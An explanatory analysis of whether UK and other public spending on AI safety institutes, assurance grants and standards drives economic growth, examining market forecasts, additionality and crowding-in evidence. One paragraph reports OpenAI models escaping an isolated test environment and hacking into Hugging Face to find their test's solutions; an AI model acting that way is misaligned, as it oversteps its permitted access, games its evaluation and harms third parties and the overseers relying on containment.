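# Whether public investment in AI safety and assurance can drive industry growth

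## What governments are paying for, and what counts as growth

Public investment in AI safety and assurance is government spending on finding out whether AI systems are safe, making them safer, and helping firms sell safety checks. It pays for state laboratories that test new models, research grants, testing startups and the writing of standards. Governments justify the spending mainly on security grounds, though some also argue that AI people can trust will attract investors, create jobs and spread faster through the economy.

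British ministers openly make an economic case for funding AI security. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announces an extra £120 million for the country's AI Security Institute (AISI, the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) and says that the wider security package "gives investors and innovators confidence to build here" and will help drive adoption. When AISI opened a £5 million research fund in March 2025, the UK government likewise promised more public confidence, more use of AI and more growth. The Australian government's *National AI Plan*, by contrast, has separate goals for attracting investment, spreading the benefits of AI and keeping Australians safe, and it places the country's new AI Safety Institute under safety. An institute could do the job its government set it up to do without producing any growth, so the economic claim needs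 its own evidence.

### Assurance and safety research

AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system is safe and works as intended. Suppose a hospital wants to buy a model that flags possible tumours on chest X-rays. The developer says it detects 94% of tumours. Before signing, the hospital hires a firm to test the model on several thousand of the hospital's past X-rays, from patients whose diagnoses doctors have since confirmed. The firm counts missed tumours and false alarms, overall and separately for men and women, older and younger patients, and each make of scanner. It finds, say, that the model detects 91% of tumours overall but only 78% on images from the oldest scanner. Counting the errors is measurement, judging that 78% is too low for clinical use is evaluation, and reporting the results to the hospital is communication. The hospital can then decline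 to buy the model, negotiate, or buy it and not use it on images from the oldest scanner.

The developer or the hospital could have run these tests itself. In third-party assurance, an organisation independent of both does the work. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) argues that independence matters because the public cares as much about who checks a system as about how. It also concedes that independent firms make up a fairly small part of the British assurance market.

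AI safety research aims to make AI systems reliable, secure, understandable and resistant to misuse. In the hospital's case, a safety researcher would want to know why the model fails on the old scanner, and whether some method could reveal that kind of failure in any imaging model before it affects a patient. An assurance firm can charge a customer for testing one system, but a published research method is free to everyone, including the inventor's competitors. Private firms therefore have less reason to pay for the research, which is the usual argument for the state doing so.

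Government money in this field goes to four kinds of work:

- Testing institutes. AISI is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). In Civil Service World's *Spending Review* report, its job is to do research and build infrastructure for understanding what advanced AI can do, and to develop and test ways of reducing the risks.
- Research grants. Besides the £5 million fund, AISI leads the Alignment Project, which pays for research on making AI systems behave as their designers intend. The UK government announced it in July 2025 with over £15 million from an international coalition that includes Canada's institute.
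- Support for assurance firms. The British example is an £11 million AI Assurance Innovation Fund for new testing methods and tools. A government can also help firms by buying from them. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* does this for AI start-ups of many kinds.
- Standards and accreditation. A standard sets out how to do a test, so that two firms testing the same model should get comparable results. Accreditation is formal recognition by an authorised body that an auditor or laboratory is competent; in Britain that body is UKAS, the national accreditation service.

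The hospital cannot easily tell whether the testing firm is any good, a problem that standards and accreditation address. In 2025 the UK government found that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It also cited a World Privacy Forum report suggesting that as many as 38% of AI governance tools may rely on measures that could cause harm. Officials considered accrediting firms and certifying their test procedures, but judged the market too young for either. They chose to start with a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assurance professional needs.

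Budget headlines tend to combine these categories with others. *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) counted more than £700 million for "AI safety and British tech firms" in the budget of 28 October 2026. That sum includes the new money for AISI, but also £165 million for biosecurity and £60 million for the Sovereign AI Fund, which invests directly in British AI companies. If someone compared the whole £700 million with a rise in AI investment, part of that rise would be the government's own share purchases.

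### Three outcomes that share one word

"Growth" in these announcements can mean any of three things.

1. A larger assurance industry: more firms selling tests, audits and tools, with more staff and a higher gross value added (GVA), which is the value of what firms produce minus the value of the goods and services they use up in producing it. The British industry's GVA was about £1 billion in 2024 by the government's estimate.
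2. More private investment and more jobs in AI generally, most of them in companies that build or sell AI and have nothing to do with assurance.
3. Higher output across the economy, because more hospitals, banks and builders use AI and produce more with it.

Evidence for one kind of growth is not evidence for the others, and they can even move in opposite directions. If a law required every hospital to buy an audit each year, the assurance industry would grow at once, but the audits would be a cost to the hospitals. Output in the wider economy would rise only if the audits led hospitals to choose better systems, or to use AI they would otherwise have avoided, and the gain exceeded the cost of the audits. AI could also spread quickly through offices with hardly any independent testing, so that output rises while the assurance industry stays small.

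### How the spending is supposed to work

Public money can pay for test methods and trained people, and assurance firms can then turn the methods into products, but customers may not buy them. For example, a grant can fund a new testing tool, but a hospital that has no duty to test and sees no benefit in testing will not buy it. Demand for assurance also derives from the use of AI, since a hospital that doesn't use AI doesn't need an AI audit. The British government's forecast of a far larger assurance industry by 2035 holds only if barriers to AI adoption come down. AI use is therefore at least as plausible a cause of growth in assurance as the reverse, and we can't tell which is the cause just from seeing both rise together.

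Public funding could raise or lower private investment in research. Publicly funded findings and publicly trained researchers may make private research cheaper or more promising, so that companies spend more of their own money (crowding in). Or companies may cut back on work that the state now does for them (crowding out). DSIT (2025) estimates that each pound of public spending on research and development leads to an average of £2 of private research spending across all fields, but the figure for safety research may be much higher or lower. HM Treasury's appeal to investor confidence relies on a different mechanism, in which public spending makes accidents and cyber attacks look less likely to people deciding where to build.

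Higher output is the form of growth that depends on the most steps. Buyers must find the assurance credible, and they must have been holding back because of doubts about safety or performance. A test report will not persuade a buyer who lacks money, skilled staff or a use for the product. The system must then raise productivity once it is in use. Koopman reports that the Treasury, citing estimates from the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries), said AI could add between 0.4 and 1.3 percentage points a year to British productivity growth over the next decade. That range covers AI as a whole, and only the part that comes from adoption made possible by assurance can be attributed to assurance.

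Even a small share of AI's contribution to growth would be worth a lot, which is probably why advocates of the spending emphasise this outcome. If AI adds one percentage point to output in a year and a twentieth of that gain depends on assurance, then assurance would account for £1.5 billion in an economy of roughly £3 trillion. AISI's yearly budget is about £60 million. But the twentieth is an invented figure, and if the share were a thousandth, the gain would be £30 million, less than the institute costs. The argument depends almost entirely on this share, which is not given by either the Treasury or the OECD range.

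### Additionality, displacement and leakage

Whichever outcome a government wants, it needs to know how much of the growth its money caused. Three concepts from the evaluation of public spending help with this, and an invented example about jobs shows how they work.

A government gives £10 million to a group of assurance firms. Two years later, the firms report 100 new jobs. Because the market was already growing, the firms would have created 30 of those jobs without the grants. The programme's additionality, meaning the part of the outcome that would not have happened without the public money, is therefore 70 jobs.

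The firms filled 25 of those 70 jobs by hiring specialists away from other companies in the same country, which could not replace them and shrank by 25 jobs. This is displacement, meaning growth in the supported activity at the expense of other activity. Of the remaining 45 jobs, 10 are in the firms' foreign offices. Economists call this leakage, because the benefit goes to people in another country. The country that paid has gained 35 jobs.

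Each job cost the taxpayer £100,000 on the firms' own count and about £286,000 on the net count. A programme can still be worth funding at the higher figure, since the jobs may be productive and the safety benefits are additional. The 100 jobs are easy to observe, but nobody can observe the 30 that the firms would have created without the grants. An evaluator has to estimate that number, for instance from similar firms that applied and narrowly missed out. A press release that gives only the firms' count doesn't show how many of the jobs the grants caused.

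Displacement and leakage are both likely to be large in this field. British assurance providers told the UK government that they struggle to find people with the right mix of skills, from machine learning to law. A new public programme will therefore cause displacement at first by hiring many of these people from existing employers, and the pool will grow only as fast as universities and companies can train more. Leakage is likely because a method for testing AI models, once published, is as useful to a laboratory in California as to one in London. That is good for safety, and presumably what the Alignment Project's international funders want, but a finance ministry counting domestic jobs would have to treat it as a loss.

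### How much governments spend

DSIT set AISI's budget at £66 million for the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years, noting that the money would maintain current operations. The budget for those four years totals £240 million and is flat in cash terms, so it buys less each year as prices rise. HM Treasury did not state what period the extra £120 million of October 2026 covers, so its effect on the annual budget is unclear. It would raise the budget from £60 million a year to £100 million if spread evenly over the three financial years from 2027/28 to 2029/30, or triple one year's budget if spent in a single year.

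International comparisons in the press need some care. *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI* (Weatherall, 2026) gives the Australian institute A$29.4 million over four years, but the government's own figure is A$29.9 million. *AI on a budget* (Dudley-Nicholson) puts AISI's yearly budget at "$120 million", which appears to be £60 million converted to Australian dollars; the match with the new £120 million is a coincidence. It also reports that only A$3.5 million of the Australian money falls in the institute's first financial year. Both articles put Canada's institute at 50 million dollars over five years, but only Weatherall specifies the currency, as Australian dollars. Neither comparison includes Japan or the United States, which also run public institutes of this kind.

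| Body | Amount | Period | Average per year | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (United Kingdom) | £66 million | 2025/26 | £66 million | DSIT |
| AISI, planned budget | £240 million (about A$460 million) | 2026/27 to 2029/30 | £60 million (about A$115 million) | DSIT; Weatherall for the conversion |
| AISI, additional money | £120 million | Announced 24 October 2026, period not stated | Unknown | HM Treasury |
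| Australia's AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million | Four years | About A$7.5 million | Australian government |
| Canada's AI Safety Institute | About A$50 million | Five years | About A$10 million | Weatherall |
| Singapore's AI Safety Institute | About A$11 million | Each year | About A$11 million | Weatherall |
| For comparison: OpenAI, all research and development | US$19 billion | 2025 | US$19 billion | Weatherall |

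Before the new money, Britain planned to spend roughly ten times as much a year as Canada or Singapore and about fifteen times as much as Australia. But AISI is a small part of Britain's public research spending. UK Research and Innovation, the main public funder of research, has £1.6 billion for AI over the same four years, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. AISI's planned £240 million is about 15% of that, and about 0.4% of DSIT's £58.5 billion research budget.

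The institutes' budgets are very small compared with a leading AI company's spending. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted £120 million to US$161 million. At that rate, AISI's planned four-year budget is about US$322 million, which OpenAI spent on research and development in a little over six days of 2025. OpenAI's figure covers all its research, most of it presumably on making models more capable, so it is a poor guide to the company's spending on safety. AISI's yearly budget is about 0.002% of British output, too small for the spending itself to affect growth noticeably. Any growth it produces would have to come from changing what companies, investors and buyers of AI do with their own money.

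## The size of the AI assurance industry and the forecasts of its growth

The estimate that AI assurance contributes £1.01 billion a year in gross value added (GVA) to the British economy comes from one study, which DSIT commissioned from Frontier Economics to find out how large the market was and how far it could grow. The study also estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in the UK, with 12,572 employees. *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* is Frontier Economics' own summary of the study, and DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024) combines the results with surveys and interviews.

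### What the £1 billion contains

Only 84 of the 524 firms specialise in assurance. Another 225 develop AI, 182 are diversified businesses that also sell assurance, and 33 are in-house adopters, which appear to be companies that check the AI they use themselves. The specialised firms, most of them small, contribute about £0.36 billion, a little over a third of the total. The other £0.65 billion comes from companies whose main business is something else. In the hospital example, the independent tester might be one of the 84, and the company that built the imaging model and tested it before sale might be one of the 225.

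DSIT also reports that specialised firms and AI developers employ 96% of the assurance workforce. That leaves about 500 people at the 215 diversified and in-house firms, or two or three each, so these firms hardly affect the size of the industry even though they make up about 40% of the headline count. Developers affect it much more, and their testing teams will probably grow as they build more AI, whether or not a government supports independent auditors.

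AI assurance firms are hard to count because no official industry code identifies AI companies, let alone companies that check AI. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study methodological annex* describes how researchers used language models to identify AI firms from websites, news and other sources, then added data from sources such as the company register. An earlier Frontier Economics study, *What do we know about the data assurance market in the UK?*, took a similar approach to data assurance, meaning services that build confidence in data. Its researchers crawled the web for descriptions that more than 2 million British businesses gave of their services.

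If the consultancy found AI assurance firms the same way, its count depends on the terms firms use. DSIT found that people in financial services prefer "AI risk management" and "AI governance" to "AI assurance", and that the American standards agency NIST also uses the term "risk management". A search for "AI assurance" would miss suppliers who use the other terms, and more of them in the US than in Britain. This is a reason to be cautious about the finding that Britain's assurance market is larger, relative to its economy, than those of the US, Germany and France.

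The £1.01 billion covers only the assurance activities of the 524 firms. For developers, this requires an estimate of how much of each company's output is assurance, and DSIT's main text gives the results of this split but not the rule behind it. Suppose a developer has a GVA of £20 million and a tenth of its staff test models. An analyst might count £2 million as assurance, or £1 million if half of the testing is ordinary debugging. Halving the share at every non-specialised firm would reduce the estimate for the industry from £1.01 billion to about £0.69 billion, and doubling it would raise the estimate to about £1.66 billion.

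The definition was probably broad. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* counted 86,139 jobs in AI companies that year. The roughly 12,000 assurance staff at specialised firms and developers would be about one in seven of them. This fraction is rough because the two studies drew up their lists separately, but it is surprisingly high for an industry that ministers describe as nascent.

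The UK government's 2025 roadmap gives two counts of AI assurance companies and doesn't reconcile them. The foreword gives more than 524 companies "operating in the market", while the introduction, citing DSIT's 2024 analysis, gives 161 "UK-based assurance firms". Perhaps the 161 have their headquarters in Britain and the other 363 are foreign companies with British operations. In that case nearly 70% of the firms are foreign, and some of the profits from any growth would go abroad.

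DSIT's evidence that the market is expanding includes a rise in the number of specialised assurance firms, from 17 in a 2023 study of the AI sector to 84 in Frontier Economics' count. But the 2023 study covered AI companies of every kind, while Frontier Economics searched specifically for assurance firms, and a dedicated search will find more of them even if the market has not grown.

### Three forecasts

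Two of the three forecasts start from the £1.01 billion figure. The third, from the investment firm Juniper Ventures, covers the whole world. Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways (2024) brought it into the British debate in *Assuring growth*, a briefing for the Social Market Foundation, a London think tank.

| Forecast | Start | End | Implied growth per year | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Economics, UK | £1.01 billion GVA, 2024 | £6.53 billion GVA, 2035 | 18.5% | Growth of the past five years continues |
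| UK government roadmap, UK | £1.01 billion GVA, 2024 | £18.8 billion GVA, 2035 | 30% | Barriers to AI adoption come down |
| Juniper Ventures, world | $1.6 billion market, 2023 | $276 billion market, 2030 | 109% | New assurance technologies reach the market at scale |

Frontier Economics reached its forecast of £6.53 billion in 2035 by assuming that the market would keep growing at about its recent pace, even if many current barriers persisted. This is the closest the debate has to a forecast without new policy. If the industry were worth exactly that much in 2035, it would suggest that later government action had added nothing. The forecast is not entirely free of government support, because the government was already funding programmes such as the AI Standards Hub, which helps British organisations take part in writing technical standards. It may also be too low. An industry growing at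 18.5% a year would have been worth about £430 million in 2019, so most of the trend comes from before ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

The £18.8 billion figure is a minimum in the roadmap's foreword, which has the market reaching "over" that amount, and a maximum in a ministerial statement from the same day, which has "as much as" that amount (republished on the website Parallel Parliament, 2025). The figure also depends on AI adoption, which could rise because AI gets cheaper or better, or because businesses hire people who can use it. Demand for assurance would then rise without an assurance policy, so the £12.3 billion difference between £6.53 billion and £18.8 billion should not be treated as the value of supporting assurance.

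Economists call demand for assurance a derived demand because it depends on demand for AI. Spending on assurance equals spending on AI multiplied by the share that goes to assurance. The British industry would have to grow almost nineteenfold to reach the roadmap's figure. That could happen if AI spending rose almost nineteenfold and the share stayed constant, or if AI spending rose tenfold and the share nearly doubled.

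Recent forecasts suggest that growth in AI spending currently matters more than growth in the share spent on security. Gartner (2026), a research company, expects worldwide spending on AI to rise by 47% in 2026, to about $2.6 trillion. In a separate forecast, Gartner (2026) expects spending on securing AI to rise by 83%, to $2.8 billion. If security's share of AI spending stayed constant, security spending would also rise by 47%, so the growth of AI spending accounts for more than half of the increase. The rest comes from a rise of about a quarter in the share, which would still be only 0.11%. A government that wants credit for growth in this market would have to show that it raised either the share or the use of AI.

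DSIT argues that assurance will keep growing because demand for it derives from demand for AI, and cites a prediction that the British AI market will exceed $1 trillion by 2035. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the forecast of £6.53 billion for assurance. British AI companies had revenue of £23.9 billion in 2024, or about $31 billion, so a trillion-dollar market would be roughly 32 times as large. Assurance would grow only six and a half times over the same period, so its share of AI spending would fall by about four-fifths. Either the trillion-dollar figure includes much more than AI companies' revenue, or at least one of the two forecasts is badly wrong.

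### How the $276 billion compares with 2026

Juniper Ventures' forecast requires the market to more than double every year for seven years. If the market grew at a constant rate from $1.6 billion in 2023, it would reach about $14.5 billion in 2026, a year close enough to the present to allow comparison with other estimates.

Gartner's $2.8 billion for securing AI is about a fifth of that. It covers security for AI applications, control of how staff use AI, governance platforms, gateways and a large "other" category. Gartner expects growth to slow to 69% in 2027, and even if the market kept growing at that rate until 2030, it would reach only $23 billion. Another research firm, Dell'Oro Group, expects a market of nearly $8 billion in 2030, out of perhaps $400 billion in total enterprise AI spending, according to ISE Magazine's *New Report Projects $8 Billion Opportunity for AI Systems Security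 by 2030*. If total spending were $400 billion, a $276 billion assurance market would take up more than two-thirds of companies' AI budgets.

These comparisons suggest that the forecast is too high, but not conclusively, because Juniper Ventures used a much broader definition. As Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways explain, "AI assurance technology" includes techniques for making AI follow its developers' goals, tamper-proof enclosures for chips, watermarks for AI-generated content, content moderation, and AI that defends businesses against cyber attacks. Many of these products are at an early stage or do not exist yet. Gartner expects spending on what it calls AI cybersecurity to reach $51 billion in 2026. If most of that spending fits Juniper Ventures' definition, the market has already exceeded the forecast. The forecast for 2026 could therefore be five times too high or less than a third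 of the true figure, depending on what one counts as AI assurance technology.

Analysts disagree about the current size of the market. Dell'Oro Group puts AI systems security at virtually zero, while Gartner's nearest category is worth billions. Gartner's own figures also vary. In February, *Global AI Regulations Fuel Billion-Dollar Market for AI Governance Platforms* (2026) put the year's spending on AI governance at $492 million, while the company's August forecast put governance platforms at $275 million. The two figures may cover different categories, which would not be clear from either figure alone.

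Juniper Ventures also has a financial interest in the forecast. The certification company DNV, which has committed $2.5 million to Juniper's second fund, describes Juniper as an early-stage investor devoted exclusively to AI assurance, and such an investor can raise money more easily if its backers expect an enormous market. The forecast could still be right, but this interest is a reason to want a second estimate that uses the same definition. The estimates above all use narrower or different definitions.

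### A British share worth £18 billion

Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways used the world forecast to estimate British revenue. They calculated from Statista figures that Britain had about 8.5% of the global cyber security market in 2022. If British firms won the same share of a $276 billion market, they would earn almost $24 billion, or £18 billion, in annual revenue by 2030. The researchers said the exact return was difficult to predict and thought Britain might win a larger share.

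Any doubt about the $276 billion figure also applies to this result. With Dell'Oro Group's figure of $8 billion, the same 8.5% would be worth about £0.5 billion. The calculation also assumes that Britain will do as well in AI assurance as in cyber security, an older industry with different customers.

The British and global figures cannot be measuring the same industry. Juniper Ventures' growth path puts the world market at about $3.3 billion in 2024. Frontier Economics' figure for Britain that year is £1.01 billion, or about $1.3 billion, which would be 40% of the world total. A like-for-like share would be even higher, because GVA leaves out what firms pay their suppliers and market size normally includes it. Nobody in this debate claims that Britain's share is that large. Frontier Economics probably counted a lot of consulting and developers' own testing that Juniper Ventures left out.

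The briefing recommends that the government spend £10 million on seed grants and an initial £50 million on prizes and other payments for results. The £18 billion is the revenue of all British firms in the market, including those that would have succeeded without a grant, so its ratio of 300 to one to this £60 million is not the programme's return. The briefing does not estimate how much the £60 million would raise Britain's share, which a finance ministry would need to know. If the programme lifted the share from 8.4% to 8.5%, British firms' revenue would rise by about £0.2 billion a year, even in a $276 billion market.

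### The demand gap

Another reason to expect growth, according to DSIT, is that customers could spend between £1.08 billion and £5.05 billion more on assurance than suppliers currently earn. The upper figure is nearly five times the lower one, so the estimate is very uncertain.

The gap is mostly spending that might happen if more buyers wanted assurance, rather than demand that auditors are too busy to meet. DSIT found that many potential buyers do not know what assurance services involve. In its survey of 1,347 business leaders, 94% were familiar with compliance audits, but only 35% had heard of red teaming, which means attacking a system on purpose to find its weaknesses. Only 44% felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules. Frontier Economics attributes the gap to four market barriers, including buyers' lack of information.

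The gap is measured in turnover and the £1.01 billion in GVA, so the two can't be added together. ICAEW's *Where are we now with AI assurance?* (2025), an article from a professional body for accountants, mistakenly gives the £1 billion as revenue. In the UK government's figures for the whole AI sector, GVA was between 35% and 49% of revenue from 2022 to 2024. If assurance firms are similar, a GVA of £1.01 billion corresponds to a turnover of £2.0 billion to £2.9 billion. Closing the gap would then raise turnover by between about 40% and about 250%.

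Public money could plausibly close part of the gap. DSIT proposed an online platform to explain assurance to businesses and direct them to suppliers, which might persuade some to buy it. But DSIT did not estimate how many would buy it, or how many would have learned about assurance anyway as they used more AI.

### How the forecasts became effects of policy

None of these figures estimates what public spending adds. Frontier Economics extended a trend, the roadmap's figure depends on AI adoption, and the Social Market Foundation's depends on the size of the world market and a share of it. But people who repeat the figures often link them to government action.

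The 2024 DSIT publication can itself be misread as making the £6.53 billion forecast conditional on action. In his foreword, the Secretary of State, Peter Kyle, wrote that the market could move beyond £6.53 billion "if action is taken". Read strictly, this means that only the amount above £6.53 billion depends on action, but it only becomes clear well into the document that reaching £6.53 billion requires none. Out-Law's *UK government outlines actions to facilitate AI assurance market growth*, a law firm's news report, puts the projected sixfold growth in the same sentence as the steps the government needs to take to expand the market.

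The £18 billion claim changed in a similar way. The briefing said British firms could earn that much if they won a certain share of the market. The Social Market Foundation's press release, *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year*, said that fostering a thriving group of firms "could unlock" it. Greenberg's *AI Assurance Tech Could Bring £18M to UK By 2030* then said that *funding* such firms could unlock it. Her article gives the figure as £18 billion in the text but £18 million in the headline.

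*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the ecosystem that has grown up around AISI and the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park with 12,500 jobs and an annual contribution of over £1 billion. These figures are Frontier Economics' totals for the entire British industry, from a study finished in May 2024, only six months after AISI opened. If employment was growing at 18.5% a year, the industry had about 11,500 jobs before AISI existed and gained about 1,000 in those six months, some of which would have appeared without it. The article also names a think tank, the Centre for the Governance of AI, as part of the ecosystem, but DSIT left non-profit and research organisations out of its count.

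Cavanaugh and Camilleri also say the roadmap forecasts that the industry will reach almost £20 billion a year by 2030 with "the right interventions". The roadmap forecasts £18.8 billion by 2035 if AI is used more widely. Reaching that figure by 2030 would take growth of 63% a year instead of 30%. AISI may well have helped assurance firms, for example by giving away testing software they would otherwise have had to write, but a count of all the jobs in the industry cannot measure that help.

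No newer official count of the assurance industry seems to be in use. *One year on*, written by the technology trade body techUK for the roadmap's first anniversary in 2026, still gives the 2024 totals and mentions the potential £18.8 billion without the condition attached to it. The government has newer figures for AI as a whole. The 2024 sector study found that GVA rose by 103% in a year and employment by 33%. The government also has Perspective Economics' *Market analysis of cyber security for AI and software security*, which found 66 British firms engaged in AI security. AI security is a narrower activity than assurance, so that count does not show whether the number of assurance firms has risen or fallen from 524.

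The industry's GVA in 2026 should be about £1.4 billion if it is following Frontier Economics' trend, and about £1.7 billion if it is on the path to £18.8 billion. The 2024 total would fall by about the same £0.3 billion if analysts halved the assurance share of non-specialised firms, so they will not be able to tell which path the industry is on unless the next study uses the same definitions as the last one.

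## Whether public research money raises private research spending

Even an accurate measure of the assurance industry's size in 2035 would not show how much of its growth came from public research money. Economists have estimated the effect of public research money in medicine, defence and energy, but nobody seems to have done so for AI safety.

### Why companies may spend too little

Companies may buy too little assurance because they can't judge its quality. Suppose a thorough test of the hospital's imaging model costs £100,000 to carry out and is worth £150,000 to the hospital, while a superficial test costs £20,000 and is worth nothing. A hospital that can't tell them apart, and thinks half of all testers are thorough, will pay at most £75,000. Thorough testers can't cover their costs at that price, so they leave the market, and the hospital then has no reason to pay for a test. Accreditation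 or required audits might solve this problem, but research grants don't, because buyers won't pay more for a better test if they can't recognise it.

A different problem for safety research is that competitors can use published results for free. Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues argue in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that both countries and companies may therefore spend too little on it, hoping to benefit from others' work.

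Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways say that assurance start-ups also face uncertainty about what the rules will be and which tools customers will find most useful, and that they would have to invest in technologies for which demand is still weak. For example, a start-up may wait for demand from hospitals before building a tool to audit their AI, while the hospitals wait for the tool to have a track record.

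In July 2026, OpenAI announced that two of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and hacked into the AI hosting platform Hugging Face, looking for the solutions to the test they were taking. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a US advocacy group, responded with *Preventing the Next Hugging Face Hack*. It blames the slow progress of assurance on competition, which pushes companies to spend on more capable models, and on the difficulty of the research. Engineers could not fix OpenAI's models by finding and correcting a faulty line of code, as they can with ordinary software. ARI considers philanthropy too small to fill the gap and wants Congress to pay for the research.

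Competition can cause a market failure, but difficulty alone doesn't, because the research is just as hard for a scientist with a government grant. Difficulty supports ARI's case only if it makes the payoff so distant or uncertain that private investors won't fund the research.

An obvious objection is that OpenAI already had strong commercial reasons to prevent the accident, since few customers want a model that attacks other companies. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, accepts part of this. Companies will fix failures that cost them money, such as chatbots that give bad customer service or self-driving cars that crash. Kraprayoon expects too little private research on three other problems:

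- why models develop unexpected abilities, which takes expensive fundamental research with little immediate return
- how to protect AI infrastructure against attacks by foreign states, which takes years and may require companies to coordinate
- how to prevent failures that arise when many AI agents interact, where it is unclear who would be liable.

This seems a better argument than a general claim that companies neglect safety, but officials may find it hard to apply. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI more capable. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably improves safety and also helps sell the model, so a company that asks for a grant to develop it may have planned to pay for the work anyway.

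### When a grant adds private spending

Suppose two companies each have a research project that costs £10 million. Project A would earn its company £8 million, so the company won't do it. Project B would earn its company £12 million, so that company will go ahead anyway. The government can't tell which is which and gives each company £3 million. Project A now costs its company £7 million for a return of £8 million, so the company goes ahead. Project B's company also pays £7 million, instead of the £10 million it had planned.

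| £ million | Project A | Project B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private spending without the grant | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Grant | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Private spending with the grant | 7 | 7 | 14 |
| Change in private spending | +7 | −3 | +4 |

If companies would have spent £10 million on projects without grants, but spend £14 million when the government contributes £6 million, the public money has raised private spending by £4 million, or about 67p for each public pound. A minister could still truthfully announce a leverage ratio of 2.3 to 1, because that ratio counts all £14 million of private money.

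The result depends on the mix of projects. If the government had funded only project A, private spending would have risen by £7 million. If it had funded only project B, private spending would have fallen by £3 million and total research would not have changed, which is complete crowding out. The reported leverage ratio would have been 7 to 3 in both cases.

Officials therefore want to find projects that fall just short of being profitable, while companies have an incentive to describe a project B as a project A. A project A costs £10 million and earns its company £8 million, so the country gains from funding it only if other people get more than £2 million of benefit. The argument for funding safety research rests mostly on this benefit to others, which figures for private spending don't measure.

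### Push and pull funding

The grants in this example are push funding, because the government pays in advance whether or not the research succeeds. With pull funding, it pays only for results, through prizes, milestone payments when a company reaches agreed goals, or advance market commitments, which are promises to buy a product that doesn't exist yet.

Pull funding, including prizes and milestone payments, makes up £50 million of the £60 million programme that Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways propose for Britain, and they want private donors to contribute too. For a £1 million prize, a donor might put in at least £500,000. One proposed prize would award £10 million for techniques that let an auditor confirm facts about a model, such as the absence of sensitive information in its training data, without seeing private data. Pull funding suits markets with weak demand because the government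 temporarily takes the place of the missing customers.

It also moves the risk of failure from taxpayers to companies. If a company thinks it has a one-in-five chance of winning a £10 million prize, the prize is worth £2 million to it, and it won't spend more than that unless it also expects to sell the product. A start-up may not have £2 million to spend up front. Prizes are also hard to use for early research, where nobody can define the desired result in advance. Kraprayoon therefore recommends small, fast grants for fundamental research and advance market commitments for work with clear technical milestones, such as secure computing clusters for training large models.

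Kraprayoon and Anderson-Samways cite NASA's Lunar Lander Challenge as evidence that prizes attract private money. The challenge awarded $2 million and, they say, spurred $20 million of investment. This leverage ratio has the same weakness as the 14 to 6 above. Companies that cared only about the prize money would have spent about $2 million between them, unless they badly overestimated their chances. If the competitors spent ten times as much, most of them probably had other reasons to build landers, and some might have built them without a prize.

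### What happens to company research budgets

Evaluators of real programmes don't know which projects would have gone ahead without public money. Comparing industries that receive a lot of public money with those that receive little can mislead them, because governments choose which industries to fund. If a government favours thriving industries, public and private spending will rise together even if the public money has no effect. If it supports struggling ones, a useful subsidy can look harmful. The more convincing studies use changes in public funding that were unrelated to an industry's prospects.

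Military budgets provide such changes because they rise and fall with events like the end of the Cold War and the attacks of 11 September 2001. These swings affect aerospace much more than textiles. In *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019) predicted each industry's defence research funding from the national defence research budget and the share that such industries usually receive. They used these predictions to isolate changes in public funding that the industry's own fortunes had not caused. Their data covered 26 industries in 26 countries from 1987 to 2009.

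Research has found that public funding can increase private research spending, an effect called crowding in. When public funding for an industry's research rose by 10%, companies in that industry increased their own research spending by about 5% the following year. In a separate analysis of some 12,500 French firms, a 10% rise in a firm's public funding led it to increase its own research spending by 1.2%, though this estimate is less certain.

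Moretti and colleagues convert the 5% into $6 of extra private research per public dollar, and the French result into €0.85 per public euro. The $6 figure is easy to misuse. The underlying estimate is an elasticity, the percentage change in private spending for each 1% change in public spending, and its value in dollars depends on how large the two budgets are to begin with:

extra private dollars per public dollar = elasticity × (private spending ÷ public spending)

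The preferred elasticity is 0.518, so a result of $6 of extra private research per public dollar means that private spending was between 11 and 12 times public spending. In US aerospace in 2002, companies spent $5.3 billion of their own money on research and the government gave them $4.3 billion. With those amounts, the same elasticity implies only 64 cents of extra private research per public dollar.

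A limit that matters more for AI safety is that the study's main measure of public funding counts only money that governments paid to companies for research, which excludes research in universities and government laboratories. When Moretti and colleagues added public funding for these institutions to their analysis, they found no significant effect on private research. This is weak evidence, because they included that funding only as a check and did not isolate its causal effect. But AISI is a government laboratory, so this result is closer to its work than the result for funding paid to companies.

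Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023), in *The Returns to Government R&D*, found less crowding in for the United States as a whole. They identified large changes in five federal agencies' postwar research budgets that economic conditions had probably not caused, and tracked what happened over the following 15 years. Private research spending rose only a little after an increase in non-defence funding. It rose more after an increase in defence funding, but the rise later reversed. This is compatible with the result from Moretti and colleagues, who measured the response one year later, because companies may respond quickly to defence money and then cut their spending.

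Moretti and colleagues describe the results of earlier research as mixed and refer readers to a 2016 meta-analysis of many subsidy studies by Dimos and Pugh. Two studies of American energy research disagree about the same kind of spending. According to Howell (2019), in *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy*, one found little evidence that federal money crowded out private spending, and the other found that it did. DSIT's average of £2 of private research per public pound is well within the range from 64 cents to $6, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for the figure.

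### Patents and venture capital

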